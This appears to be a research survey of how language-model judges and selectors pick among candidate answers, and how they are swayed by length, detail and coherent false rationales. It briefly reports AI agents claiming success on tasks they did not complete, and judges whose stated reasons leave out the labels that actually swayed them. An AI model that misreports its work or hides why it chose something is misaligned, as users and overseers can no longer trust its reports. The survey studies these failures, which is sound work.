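Suppose a selector must choose between a detailed answer and a plain one, and exactly one is correct. Leaving detail aside, the selector's other evidence makes the plain answer twice as likely to be correct. Suppose also that 70 percent of correct answers and 60 percent of wrong answers are detailed. The probability of getting a detailed correct answer and a plain wrong one is then 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, while the probability of getting a plain correct answer and a detailed wrong one is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The difference in detail therefore favours the detailed answer by a factor of 0.28/0.18, or about 1.56. This is less than the factor of 2 favouring the plain answer,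 so the plain answer is still more likely to be correct, at 56 percent.

Now suppose the selector assumes that 80 percent of correct answers and 50 percent of wrong ones are detailed. It calculates a factor of (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.2 × 0.5) = 4, which turns the plain answer's 2:1 lead into a 2:1 lead for the detailed one. The selector therefore picks the detailed answer with 67 percent confidence, although that answer has only a 44 percent chance of being correct. Detail is evidence of correctness here, but the selector gives it too much weight.

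The calculation assumes that, given which answer is correct, whether one answer is detailed does not depend on whether the other is. This may not hold if, for example, some questions lead everyone to give long explanations. A difference in detail is then rarer and more informative. If each of the two combinations in which only one answer is detailed becomes 8 percentage points less likely, the factor rises to 0.20/0.10 = 2, and the two answers are tied. When both answers are detailed, the factor is 1, and detail gives no reason to prefer either.

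In experiments, judges overvalued explanations, at least when they saw one answer at a time. Cai and colleagues attached explanations to both correct and wrong answers, so having an explanation was no sign that an answer was correct. Judges still became more lenient toward both, without clearly getting better at telling them apart. Of the wrong answers that judges had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they called 23 percent "definitely correct" after an explanation was added, compared with 7 percent when the added text was generic.

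The reason judges overvalue explanations is not known. They may have learned from training data that careful answers tend to be correct, and may apply the same rule to text from models that can write a careful-looking argument for any answer.

Judges make a related mistake when they assess AI agents that carry out tasks. Agents sometimes report success without having done what the user asked, and *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell these false successes from real ones. On tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, no combination of judge and prompt had an AUC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification did not help. On AppWorld, where agents work through the interfaces of apps, the same judge scored 0.37, and 0.29 when it could also read the task. The paper attributes the errors to judges treating longer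 and more complex sequences of actions as evidence that the agent had finished, even if none of the actions had made the necessary change.

### Longer reasoning as a sign of error

Longer reasoning is sometimes evidence against an answer. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) tested four open reasoning models on questions from three mathematics competitions and from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the paper compared the accuracy of the response with the shortest chain of thinking, the one with the longest, and one picked at random.

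| Model | Mathematics: shortest | Random | Longest | Science: shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% | 69.1% | 65.1% | 57.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 63.7% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 63.1% |

The longest chain was the least accurate for every model on both kinds of question. The shortest chain's advantage over a random one was much smaller than a random chain's advantage over the longest, except for Nemotron on mathematics. Unusual length is therefore stronger evidence that an answer is wrong than unusual brevity is that it is right.

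If wrong answers are long more often than correct ones, the factor in the invented example falls below 1. With long reasoning behind 60 percent of correct answers and 70 percent of wrong ones, it would be (0.6 × 0.3)/(0.4 × 0.7) = 0.64. The plain answer's lead would then grow from 2:1 to about 3:1, so a selector that rewarded length would shift the odds in the wrong direction.

Correct reasoning chains are not always shorter on hard questions, where length would be most useful to a selector. Hassid and colleagues divided the questions into thirds by how often each model answered them correctly. On the hardest third of the mathematics questions, correct chains were still shorter on average. Nemotron, for example, averaged 12,400 tokens for correct chains and 16,800 for incorrect ones. On the hardest third of the science questions, three of the four models used slightly more tokens for correct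 answers than for incorrect ones, and the fourth used the same number for both.

The wrong chains are longer because they record a search that went badly, which also limits what the result means for selectors. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used words that suggest a change of direction, such as "wait" and "alternatively", an average of 95 times in correct mathematics chains and 352 times in wrong ones. But a selector often reads something different, such as a tidy explanation that a model wrote after it had an answer. The Dubai chain shows no hesitation, and halving its length would not make it more likely to be true.

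Newer evidence makes length look even less useful for choosing between answers to the same question. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how well response length predicted correctness for eight open models on five benchmarks. It did so well on open-ended mathematics (AUC 0.757 to 0.965) but less well on multiple-choice questions (0.521 to 0.798). Of twelve confidence signals, length carried over least well between benchmarks, and for every model its AUC was lower on the other benchmarks than on one set of mathematics problems.

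Much of the high score on mathematics probably comes from differences in problem difficulty. Models give longer responses and more wrong answers on hard problems, so response length can indicate which problems a model is likely to get wrong. But all the candidates in a pool answer the same question, so its difficulty cannot help a selector choose between them. Hassid and colleagues control for difficulty by comparing responses to the same question.

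Althoubi also disputes a claim by Devic and colleagues that response length is informative because models have been trained to reason. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, the average AUC was 0.872 for models with reasoning training and 0.878 for those without it, and a model without it scored highest. Althoubi attributes the difference between the studies to the type of question, since response length varies much more in open-ended mathematics than in multiple-choice tests.

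The two studies got different results on whether length can improve a vote, which may be because they used length differently. Hassid and colleagues found that voting among the three shortest reasoning chains usually beat voting among all of them on mathematics. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by signs of confidence, including length, and none significantly beat an ordinary majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. The weighted and ordinary votes gave the same answer 98.5 percent of the time. Althoubi did not test discarding long chains, which is a stronger intervention than giving them less weight.

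### More steps, more places to fail

A rationale with many steps appears better supported than one with few, but if the conclusion depends on every step, each added step is another chance for error. If each step independently has a 95 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is about 86 percent for three steps, 60 percent for ten (0.95¹⁰), and 36 percent for twenty.

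Steps in a real argument are rarely independent. An early mistake often causes later ones, so errors tend to occur together, which makes a completely correct argument more likely than the calculation suggests. However the steps depend on each other, the probability that all ten are correct lies between 50 and 95 percent, and it reaches 95 percent only if the steps always fail together.

This is the probability that the argument is sound, and the answer may still be right if the argument isn't. A model can make a mistake that doesn't affect the result, or two that cancel out. Some details also support a conclusion independently instead of adding a step to the chain. If ten independent reference works each list Doha as the capital of Qatar, one of them could be wrong and the conclusion would still stand. A selector therefore needs to distinguish claims that depend on one another from claims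 that support the answer separately, but a long list of numbered steps can look the same in both cases.

The arithmetic is certain under its assumptions, but the claim that selectors neglect it is only a conjecture. A judge that gave credit for each sound step would rate a ten-step argument with one false step at nine out of ten, even if the false step made the answer wrong. The Dubai chain would earn two out of three, because Qatar did host the tournament and the conclusion does follow. Some judges do the opposite, like those that rejected correct restaurant recommendations more often as the account behind them grew longer. The effect of adding steps must therefore depend on how a judge treats the steps it cannot confirm.

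### Coherence in place of knowledge

A judge that lacks the correct answer can still check whether the rationale is coherent. Tu and colleagues suggest that natural reasoning misleads weak judges because it can stay coherent after an early error.

The comments judges write when they miss an error fit this account. In *C2-Faith* (2026), judges had to find steps that researchers had altered in a chain of reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to write that a step "does not follow" or contradicted something earlier when it caught the change, and that the step "directly follows" or was a valid next move when it missed it. It more often missed changes in steps full of procedural words, such as "let" and "substitute", and more often caught them in steps with fractions, roots and other concrete mathematics. The judge seems to do better when a step contains something it can calculate.

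Persuasive explanations can sway judges even when they know the correct answer, which suggests that judges don't rely on coherence only when they lack knowledge. In experiments on images, Cai and colleagues paired easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly when asked directly, yet persuasive explanations lowered its rejection rate for the wrong answers by 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5 percent correctly, and its rejection rate fell by 7.2 points. Eleven of the 14 judges became less likely to reject the wrong answers.

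Accuracy on the harder questions also did not reliably predict how well a judge resisted justifications for wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate judge on those questions, at 73.9 percent, but its rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 7.6 points with plain justifications. GPT-5.6 Luna answered only 47.2 percent correctly, but its rejection rate rose by 10.4 points. The smaller average effect on the easy questions is also imperfect evidence that knowledge protects a judge, because Cai and colleagues had a model invent the wrong answers to those questions but used real mistakes for the harder ones.

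The same issue arises when a judge sees several candidates. In the rankings by Ji and colleagues, the judge did worse than chance on the questions with the fewest correct responses. They suggest that correct and wrong rationales are harder to tell apart when a question yields few correct responses, but that would only explain a ranking no better than chance. Either the wrong rationales were more convincing than the correct ones, or the judge made the same mistakes.

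A judge that relies on what looks familiar can also reject a correct answer. Laddha and colleagues found that about 60 to 65 percent of the errors made by three small judges were acceptances of wrong answers. Many of the rest were in competition mathematics, where the judges sometimes rejected correct solutions that used unusual notation or methods. A correct answer that uses an unfamiliar method could therefore lose to a conventional wrong one, even if both are equally detailed.

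It is well established that judges accept coherent but false reasoning. The evidence only partly supports the explanation that they do so because they cannot solve the problem, since judges that can solve it are also affected.

### More candidates, more chances to be convincing

Just one convincing wrong candidate in a large pool can mislead a selector. Suppose each wrong candidate independently has a 10 percent chance of being convincing enough to win. With eight wrong candidates, the probability that at least one is convincing enough is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. With sixteen, it is 81 percent.

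Adding candidates also adds correct answers, which makes it more likely that at least one correct answer is convincing. If the pool includes two correct candidates that are each convincing 40 percent of the time, at least one will be convincing in 64 percent of pools. The selector would then often have to choose between a convincing correct answer and a convincing wrong one. The risk of being misled is greatest when the generator rarely produces a correct answer, because the additional candidates are then mostly wrong.

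The assumption that candidates are independent is doubtful, and it may be even less accurate for models that reason before answering. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. On GPQA, which has four options, this probability would be 33 percent if wrong answers were spread evenly across the three incorrect options. For Qwen3-8B, it was 65 percent without reasoning and 77 percent with it. On MATH-500, where the model could give any answer, it rose from 38 to 51 percent with reasoning. The probability was higher with reasoning for both models on all five benchmarks.

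Some of this increase could have been an artefact, since a model that reasons gets fewer problems wrong and its remaining errors come from different questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The probability still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

If the wrong candidates all make the same mistake, they will tend to be convincing or unconvincing together. The chance that at least one is convincing then falls from 57 percent towards 10 percent, but if one is, the selector probably receives several convincing arguments for the same wrong answer. It may then choose that answer both because the reasoning is convincing and because several candidates agree. However, the Qwen3 models also made fewer errors when they reasoned. The share of problems on which most of their answers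 were wrong fell by a factor of 2.7 on average, so reasoning did not clearly make voting less effective overall.

Khan and colleagues showed that deliberately choosing the most convincing of many arguments can mislead a judge that hears a single adviser. The same thing may happen by chance in ordinary pools, but this is a conjecture. It would fit the results of Ji and colleagues, where the judge's advantage over the vote shrank in larger pools, but that could also be because the vote improves as pools grow.

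### Reasons that leave out the cause

A selector asked why it chose a detailed wrong answer may not mention what influenced it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of responses with labels that should not have mattered, such as the year of writing or whether the author was human. They swapped the labels and left everything else unchanged. Half of the 200 pairs were explanations of factual topics from the online forum Reddit, and half were short stories.

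When the first of two factual explanations was labelled 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72 percent of the time. Swapping the labels lowered this by 30 points, to 42 percent. Labelling one author an expert and the other unknown shifted its choices by 18 points. Gemini was generally less sensitive, although labelling one story's author as human and the other's as a language model shifted its choices by 22 points. Some of the smaller differences, of 3 to 7 points, could be due to chance.

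Neither model mentioned a label in any of its reasons. They justified their choices by the clarity, fluency or completeness of the responses. The required format may have encouraged this, because the judge had to name its choice before giving a short reason, so the reason could not have influenced the choice. The instructions had also told the judge to consider correctness and clarity.

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports similar behaviour in models that gave up their own correct answers after an unattributed wrong answer appeared in the prompt. They usually justified the change with arguments about the question and did not mention the inserted answer. On average, they gave the new wrong answer a probability of 92 percent. In the same paper, a wrong answer moved models at a rate of 91.6 percent when it was presented as repeated text, compared with 51.3 percent when it came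 from one named speaker. A detailed rationale often repeats its conclusion, so part of its effect might come from the repetition and not from the argument. None of the studies compared here tested this on selectors.

These experiments show that models can leave labels and inserted answers out of their explanations. They may plausibly do the same with length and detail. A selector swayed by the three steps of the Dubai chain might write that the answer was better supported. That statement could be its honest assessment, a description of the detail that misled it, or both. Judges sometimes name a cue that influenced them, as one of Land's apparently did when it cited the popularity of a grid. But a selector's failure to mention length is not evidence that length had no effect.

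## Changing what the selecting model reads

A selector's stated reasons are not a reliable safeguard, but a developer can control what the selector reads. If it reads only the answers, no rationale can mislead it, and the judge in the ranking experiments by Ji and colleagues did almost as well this way as with the rationales included. But the selector must then work out the answer itself. If it cannot recall the capital of Qatar, for example, it has nothing to help it choose between "Dubai" and "Doha". Showing every rationale in full provides the most evidence but also the most text that could mislead the selector. A compromise is to show only the steps just after the rationales start to disagree.

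### Comparing rationales where they diverge

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* describes a system of this kind, called AgentAuditor. It works in four stages:

1. The system cuts each rationale into steps. Each step should contain one operation, factual claim or calculation.
2. It merges the steps into a tree. It adds one rationale at a time and compares each step with those that already follow the same point in the tree, using numerical representations of their meaning. If the closest match is similar enough, the two steps merge. Otherwise the new step starts a branch.
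3. Wherever the tree splits, the system gives a model, called the auditor, the steps that lead up to the split and the next few steps of each branch.
4. The auditor picks the branch with the better reasoning. The system follows that branch to the next split and continues until it reaches an answer.

Suppose four agents answer the question about the World Cup host's capital, and all four begin with "Qatar hosted the tournament". Three continue with "The capital of Qatar is Dubai", and one of them adds several sentences about Dubai's palaces and ministries. The fourth continues with "The capital of Qatar is Doha". Dubai wins a majority vote three to one. In the tree, the shared first step leads to two branches, one for Dubai and one for Doha, so the three copies of the mistake become a single branch. If the auditor sees only one step from each branch, it also doesn't see the added sentences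 about palaces and ministries.

The auditor now has the exact claim in dispute, but it must still determine which version is true. In mathematics, it can often do this by comparing each agent's steps with the question. In one of the paper's examples, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so they need three of each. Two agents made errors that an auditor can find this way. One added the two kinds of slices together before converting them to pizzas, and the other counted Kate, who was buying the pizzas, as a seventh eater.

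The merging stage can also wrongly combine steps that conflict. "The capital of Qatar is Dubai" and "The capital of Qatar is Doha" differ by one word, so a measure of similarity in meaning might treat them as the same step. The auditor would then never compare them directly. AgentAuditor's prompt has a field for different answers from agents within one branch, so its developers evidently expected some branches to include agents that disagree.

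### Training the auditor to resist the majority

The auditor is told to ignore popularity, but it sees how many agents support each branch. To stop it from favoring the branch with more support, the developers trained it on questions with known answers. They kept questions that some agents got right and others got wrong, and found the earliest relevant split between the two groups. The auditor learned to prefer the branch that led to the correct answer over the most competitive wrong one.

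The training uses direct preference optimisation, which compares the auditor with a fixed copy of itself from before training. For a choice *y*, let *r*(*y*) be its log-probability under the trained auditor minus its log-probability under the copy. The loss for each example is −log σ(β[*r*(correct) − *r*(wrong)]), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls when training makes the correct choice more likely relative to the wrong one.

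The examples include both correct and incorrect majorities. If the majority had been wrong in every example, the auditor could have scored perfectly by always choosing the branch with less support. The developers also varied the order of the branches so that the auditor could not use position to identify the correct one.

However, the labels come from the final answers, not from checking the steps. A branch that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out would count as correct. The first few steps of a wrong branch may also be sound, in which case training penalises the auditor for approving them.

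### Accuracy against a vote and an ordinary judge

The developers compared AgentAuditor with a majority vote and with an ordinary judge that read the candidates without the tree. On four of the benchmarks, the candidates came from four multi-agent systems, and the first four rows of the table average the results. The last two rows come from a separate experiment with three independent agents. MuSiQue requires combining facts from several passages, and TriviaQA asks general-knowledge questions.

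| Benchmark | Majority vote | Ordinary judge | AgentAuditor, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7% | 83.3% | 87.6% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 17.8% | 18.1% | 22.5% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 68.3% | 67.6% | 69.7% |
| MuSiQue | 29.8% | 30.5% | 34.2% |
| TriviaQA | 59.9% | 58.5% | 63.4% |

AgentAuditor was the most accurate method on every benchmark. It also used 45 percent fewer tokens than the ordinary judge because it did not read complete rationales. But the agents were small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and the advantage was smaller with stronger agents. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor beat the vote by 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and by 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

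AgentAuditor had both a different input from the ordinary judge and special training, so comparing the two does not separate the effects of these differences. The experiment on MuSiQue and TriviaQA separates them by including an untrained auditor. The next table, calculated from the published percentages, shows how many wrong votes each selector corrected and how many correct votes it replaced with wrong answers.

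| Questions | Selector | Wrong votes corrected | Correct votes spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (2,417) | Ordinary judge | 147 | 131 | 16 |
| MuSiQue | Auditor, untrained | 124 | 63 | 61 |
| MuSiQue | Auditor, trained | 186 | 80 | 106 |
| TriviaQA (3,000) | Ordinary judge | 152 | 192 | −40 |
| TriviaQA | Auditor, untrained | 105 | 73 | 32 |
| TriviaQA | Auditor, trained | 137 | 32 | 105 |

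The ordinary judge, which read the complete rationales, corrected more wrong votes than the untrained auditor on both sets of questions, but it did worse overall because it also overturned two to three times as many correct ones. AgentAuditor's short passages therefore made the untrained model less likely to overturn the vote, but did not help it find more correct answers the vote had missed. Part of this effect may come from the rest of the design, because the auditor can see how many agents support each branch and the system can fall back on the majority's answer.

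Training accounts for about two fifths of the total gain on MuSiQue and more than two thirds on TriviaQA. The ordinary judge did not receive equivalent training, so a judge trained on full rationales might have done as well. Some corrections also did not overturn a majority, because all three agents can give different answers.

### Whether short passages remove the advantage of detail

Limiting the number of steps the auditor sees reduces the advantage of a long rationale. With a limit of three per branch, a chain of thirty steps looks no longer than a chain of three. But "Doha" given without reasoning would still be a single line next to three steps for "Dubai". One step can also contain a fabricated citation, which was the most effective way to make a wrong answer attractive in the paired comparisons by Yin and colleagues.

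AgentAuditor's instructions favour concise reasoning, which might offset any remaining preference for length or replace it with a preference for brevity. Its developers did not test this by lengthening a wrong branch, but they did test the effect of branch order. Shuffling the branches changed 11.9 percent of the trained auditor's decisions on MuSiQue and 6.1 percent on TriviaQA, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each.

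A system could also rewrite all the candidates with the same layout and roughly the same length. This would remove differences in formatting and tone, but the false claim that Dubai is the capital of Qatar would remain. If a candidate is only the word "Doha", there is no reasoning to rewrite, so the system would have to write new support for it, much as an assigned debater does. The selector would then see a case for each answer, but it would be judging arguments that the original agents never made.

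Short passages can also leave out the decisive error. Suppose two agents solve a word problem, one with an equation and the other with a table, and the second makes an arithmetic mistake in its eighth step. Because their methods differ, the tree splits at the first step. If the auditor sees only three steps from each branch, it has to choose between two correct beginnings. A later split would include the mistake only if another agent used the same table and got the eighth step right. Tu and colleagues found that disruptions near the end of a rationale already affected judges less than those at the beginning, and showing only the start of each branch would leave out late mistakes altogether.

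The auditor may also have to pick the right branch at several splits to reach a correct answer, so AgentAuditor can keep more than one branch open. If the remaining branches lead to different answers, the auditor compares them again or solves the problem itself. Removing this option lowered accuracy.

### Reading everything and writing a new answer

The opposite approach is to give a model every rationale in full and let it write the final answer. In *Beyond Consensus*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) argue that this is better than voting because a rationale that reaches the wrong answer may still contain correct steps. They report that their aggregator consistently corrects more answers than it spoils, and that it recovers correct solutions even when all the agents agree on a wrong answer.

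Even when no agent has the correct answer, their rationales can together contain everything needed to construct it. Suppose two agents are asked for the capital of the country that hosted the World Cup, and both answer "Dubai". The first writes that Qatar was the host and that its capital is Dubai. The second writes that the United Arab Emirates was the host, that its capital is Dubai, and that Doha is the capital of neighbouring Qatar. An aggregator that takes the host from the first and the capital of Qatar from the second gets "Doha". AgentAuditor only selects among existing branches, so it never produced a correct answer on the 2,327 MuSiQue and TriviaQA questions for which no agent had one.

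Fadnavis and colleagues get varied rationales from a single model by rewording the question without changing its meaning. This does not make the model's errors less correlated, so it does not help a majority vote. They attribute the aggregator's gain to correct steps that appear in some rationales but not others. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) makes a similar case and trains a model called AggLM to review several complete solutions, correct them and combine their steps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *CoT-based Synthesizer*, likewise aim to produce correct answers from candidates that are all flawed.

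Such gains may not come from combining steps, because a model that reads several solutions and then writes its own is also making another attempt at the problem, perhaps with more computation than the agents used. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to give the same model the question without the rationales and let it reason for equally long. In AgentAuditor's tests on GSM8K, a model that solved the problem from scratch recovered 35 percent of the correct answers that the majority had outvoted, compared with 65 percent for the auditor. This suggests that the rationales help, at least for small models.

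Revising unanimous answers involves the same trade-off as overturning a split vote, and whether it improves accuracy depends mainly on how often those answers are right. The three MuSiQue agents agreed on 40 percent of the questions but were right on only 38 percent of those. An aggregator would therefore improve accuracy if the share of wrong answers it corrected were more than 0.6 times the share of correct answers it made wrong. On TriviaQA, where 77 percent of the unanimous answers were correct, this ratio would have to exceed 3.4. It would have to exceed 36 for the grids on which the early candidates in Land's puzzle solver strongly agreed, because nearly all of those grids were solved correctly.

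Fadnavis and colleagues report gains on science questions, competition mathematics and competitive programming, where agents can easily agree on a wrong answer. Their aggregator was right on 73.2 percent of 198 GPQA questions and 91.1 percent of 90 AIME problems, although these scores also depend on how good the candidates were. They also anchor the new answer to the majority's, which they claim provably prevents a loss of accuracy. No method can guarantee this for every question without knowing which majorities are right, so the guarantee presumably concerns average accuracy or depends on assumptions about the aggregator.

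The ordinary judge in AgentAuditor's experiments also read complete rationales, yet it spoiled about as many answers as it corrected, or more. This result is compatible with *Beyond Consensus* because the conditions were different. The judge was a small model that had to choose an existing candidate, and it never reconsidered unanimous answers. In the main experiments, ordinary judges wrote an average of only 64 tokens, which leaves little room to check several chains of reasoning. Full rationales may help only a selector that has the ability and the space to examine them.

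In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025), a model that read the complete logs of several teams of agents often beat a majority vote and never did worse. But it fell short of a perfect selector, and the paper suggests that mistakes hidden in the logs are hard for the model to spot.

A synthesising model can also leave out correct information that only one agent supplied. In one example from *AgentCollabBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini merged the outputs of three agents into a plan for handling data. One agent had specified that raw data could be kept for 97 days and that personal information had to be pseudonymised. The merged plan covered servers and processing in detail but omitted both requirements. In another example, one of two agents had labelled a rule as a critical security constraint, and the merged output omitted it. These examples do not show how often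 such omissions happen.

When agents contradict each other, the merged answer may hide the conflict. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) warns that a model trained to write coherent text can turn an unresolved disagreement into vague language that seems to satisfy both sides. If two agents argued for Dubai and Doha, the model might write that the host's capital is a major city on the Gulf, which is true of both cities but doesn't identify the capital.

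*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, 2026) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. It proposes that a diverse team of models is better than a uniform one only when the quality of aggregation exceeds a threshold, because below it the extra variety gives the aggregator more wrong material than it can sort out. If this is right, full rationales from very different agents would help a strong selector and harm a weak one.

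### Reasoning before the verdict

A developer can also leave the candidates unchanged and have the selector reason before it decides. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three small Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. The models judged pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark where one response in each pair is known to be better, and saw each pair in both orders. The table compares the accuracy of the largest judge, which has 4 billion parameters, when it reasoned and when it was helped in other ways.

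| Help given to the judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1× |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 7–9× |
| Scoring criteria | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.2–1.3× |
| Answer from a stronger model | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.2–1.6× |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.5–2.5× |

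Having the judge reason raised its accuracy by 19 points on the reasoning tasks (mathematics and coding) and by nearly as much on the hard chat questions, where the differences between responses are subtle. Giving the judge an answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet for comparison was the next most effective method on both. Detailed scoring criteria worked best for safety, where the judge has to apply a policy. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, remained below 50 percent on hard chat and safety even when it reasoned, so the method needs a model that already has some ability to judge.

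These are gains in average accuracy. Jayarao and colleagues also tested the judge on questions with verifiable answers, using another model to make the wrong answers more verbose. The judge kept the same verdict 73.9 percent of the time without reasoning and 83.5 percent of the time with it.

Part of this improvement probably occurs because the judge's verdicts are more stable in general when it reasons first. Jayarao and colleagues also tested adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, such as one saying that an assistant volunteers at an animal shelter, which can serve as a rough control. With that sentence added, the judge kept its verdict 84.3 percent of the time without reasoning and 92.8 percent with it, averaged over the same two categories, hard chat and reasoning tasks. Lengthening the worse response changed about 10 more verdicts per 100 than the irrelevant sentence did when the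 judge answered directly, and about 9 more when it reasoned first. This comparison is approximate because the two tests used different samples.

The difference was small overall but larger on the hard chat questions. Without reasoning, lengthening changed about 25 more verdicts per 100 on those questions than the irrelevant sentence did, and with reasoning it changed 17 more. On the reasoning tasks, lengthening did not clearly change more verdicts in either condition. Consistency counts every change of verdict, including changes from a wrong choice to a correct one, so these figures do not show exactly how often the longer answer won.

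Reasoning first also helped Claude Sonnet 4 reject superficially attractive wrong answers in Soumik's tests. In the image judges that Cai and colleagues tested, it usually weakened the effect of plausible explanations without eliminating it. A judge can reason at length and still accept the false premise in the Dubai chain if neither its own knowledge nor the material it is given contradicts that premise.

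## Limiting what the selecting model may decide

A developer can limit how many of a selecting model's errors reach the user, even if no change to the model's input or instructions prevents every error. The harm from these errors depends on how often the model is wrong and how often the system lets its choice override other evidence.

Suppose the majority answer is right on 700 of 1,000 questions. A judge prefers a wrong answer on 20 percent of those 700 and the correct answer on 30 percent of the other 300. If the judge can always overrule the majority, it replaces 140 correct answers with wrong ones and corrects 90, a net loss of 50. Now suppose it can overrule the majority only when a set of documents doesn't support the majority's answer. If the documents fail to support 10 percent of the correct majority answers and half of the wrong ones, the same judge replaces about 14 correct answers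 with wrong ones and corrects about 45, a net gain of 31.

The improvement comes from a condition that applies more often when the majority is wrong. The judge itself is no more accurate than before. If the condition also applied to half of the correct majorities, the judge would turn 70 correct answers into wrong ones, still more than it would fix.

### Overruling the majority only with evidence

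Zhang and colleagues tested such a condition for questions that come with retrieved documents. Their rule, Evidence-Locked Derive-Gate-Repair, uses three answers: the majority's, the judge's preferred candidate, and a "repair" that a model derives separately. An answer counts as supported if its exact words appear in the documents. The rule covers four cases:

- If the majority's answer has support, the system reports it, whatever the judge prefers.
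- If only the judge's choice has support, or the judge's choice and the repair both do, the system reports the judge's choice.
- If only the repair has support, the system reports the repair.
- If none of the three has support, the system reports the majority's answer.

The table applies the rule to the question about the capital of the World Cup host. The repair matters only in the third and fourth rows.

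| Majority | Judge's choice | Repair | Named in the documents | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doha | Dubai | – | Doha | Doha |
| Dubai | Doha | – | Doha | Doha |
| Dubai | Dubai | Doha | Doha | Doha |
| Dubai | Doha | Doha | Neither | Dubai |
| Doha | Dubai | – | Dubai | Dubai |
| Dubai | Doha | – | Both | Dubai |

In the first row, the Dubai chain misleads the judge, but the judge's preference has no effect. A longer or more fluent rationale would not help "Dubai" pass the check, because the system looks for the answer in the documents, not in the candidate's own text.

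The last two rows show how the check can fail. Suppose the only retrieved passage is about the many supporters who stayed in Dubai and flew to Qatar for matches. It contains "Dubai" but not "Doha", so a misled judge can overturn the correct majority. If the passage names both cities, a wrong majority stands even though the judge has found the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a matching phrase doesn't prove the documents answer the question. The check also rejects correct paraphrases, so a majority answer of "the United States" would have no support in a document that uses only "America".

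An earlier remedy scored each reasoning step on seven qualities, including logical validity and factual support, and combined the scores in a weighted average. Factual support had a weight of only 0.20, so a step that the documents contradicted could in principle still score above 0.5 out of 1. To prevent this, the method capped a step's score at the lower of its logic and factual scores whenever either fell below 0.5. Training a model with these scores as its reward still produced no measurable improvement over ordinary training.

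Zhang and colleagues conclude that separate checks are useful as conditions on a decision but not when combined into a single score. However, the checks were used to train a model in one case and to select among finished answers in the other, so the comparison is not a clean test of that claim.

### What the evidence rule gained

In each test, all the selectors chose from the same stored candidates. In the two larger tests, the candidates came from four trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with its reasoning switched off. The last column of the table covers the small test described earlier, where the judge did worse than the vote. In that test, a single trained version wrote all four candidates for each question.

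| Selector | GSM8K (500 questions) | HotpotQA (300 questions) | HotpotQA, separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 55.4% | 15.3% | 4 of 30 |
| Majority vote | 55.8% | 15.3% | 6 of 30 |
| Judge with full authority | 56.8% | 15.7% | 3 of 30 |
| Evidence-locked rule | 58.2% | 17.3% | 8 of 30 |

The GSM8K result provides little evidence about limiting a judge. For arithmetic, the system uses a separate branch in which a model derives an answer and checks it for consistency. The system reports that answer if it is readable and the majority answer otherwise, so the judge's preference has no effect. The rule's 1.4-percentage-point lead over the judge could also be due to chance.

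Of the 300 HotpotQA questions, the rule answered 52 correctly, the judge 47 and the vote 46. The published significance tests imply that the rule got every question right that the judge or the vote did, plus five that the judge missed and six that the vote missed. This is encouraging, but if the rule and the unrestricted judge were equally good, five differences would all favour the same one about 6 percent of the time.

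The small test matters because Zhang and colleagues developed the rule on 120 other questions and fixed it beforehand. The rule kept the majority's answer on 22 questions, used the judge's choice on four and a repair on four. The eight changes added two correct answers and lost none, but the majority had been right on only six questions, so few correct answers could have been lost.

A stronger judge might need less restriction. When the judge is reliable and the documents are poor, the rule can discard good decisions, as in the last row of the Doha and Dubai table.

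### Letting an estimate overrule the coordinator

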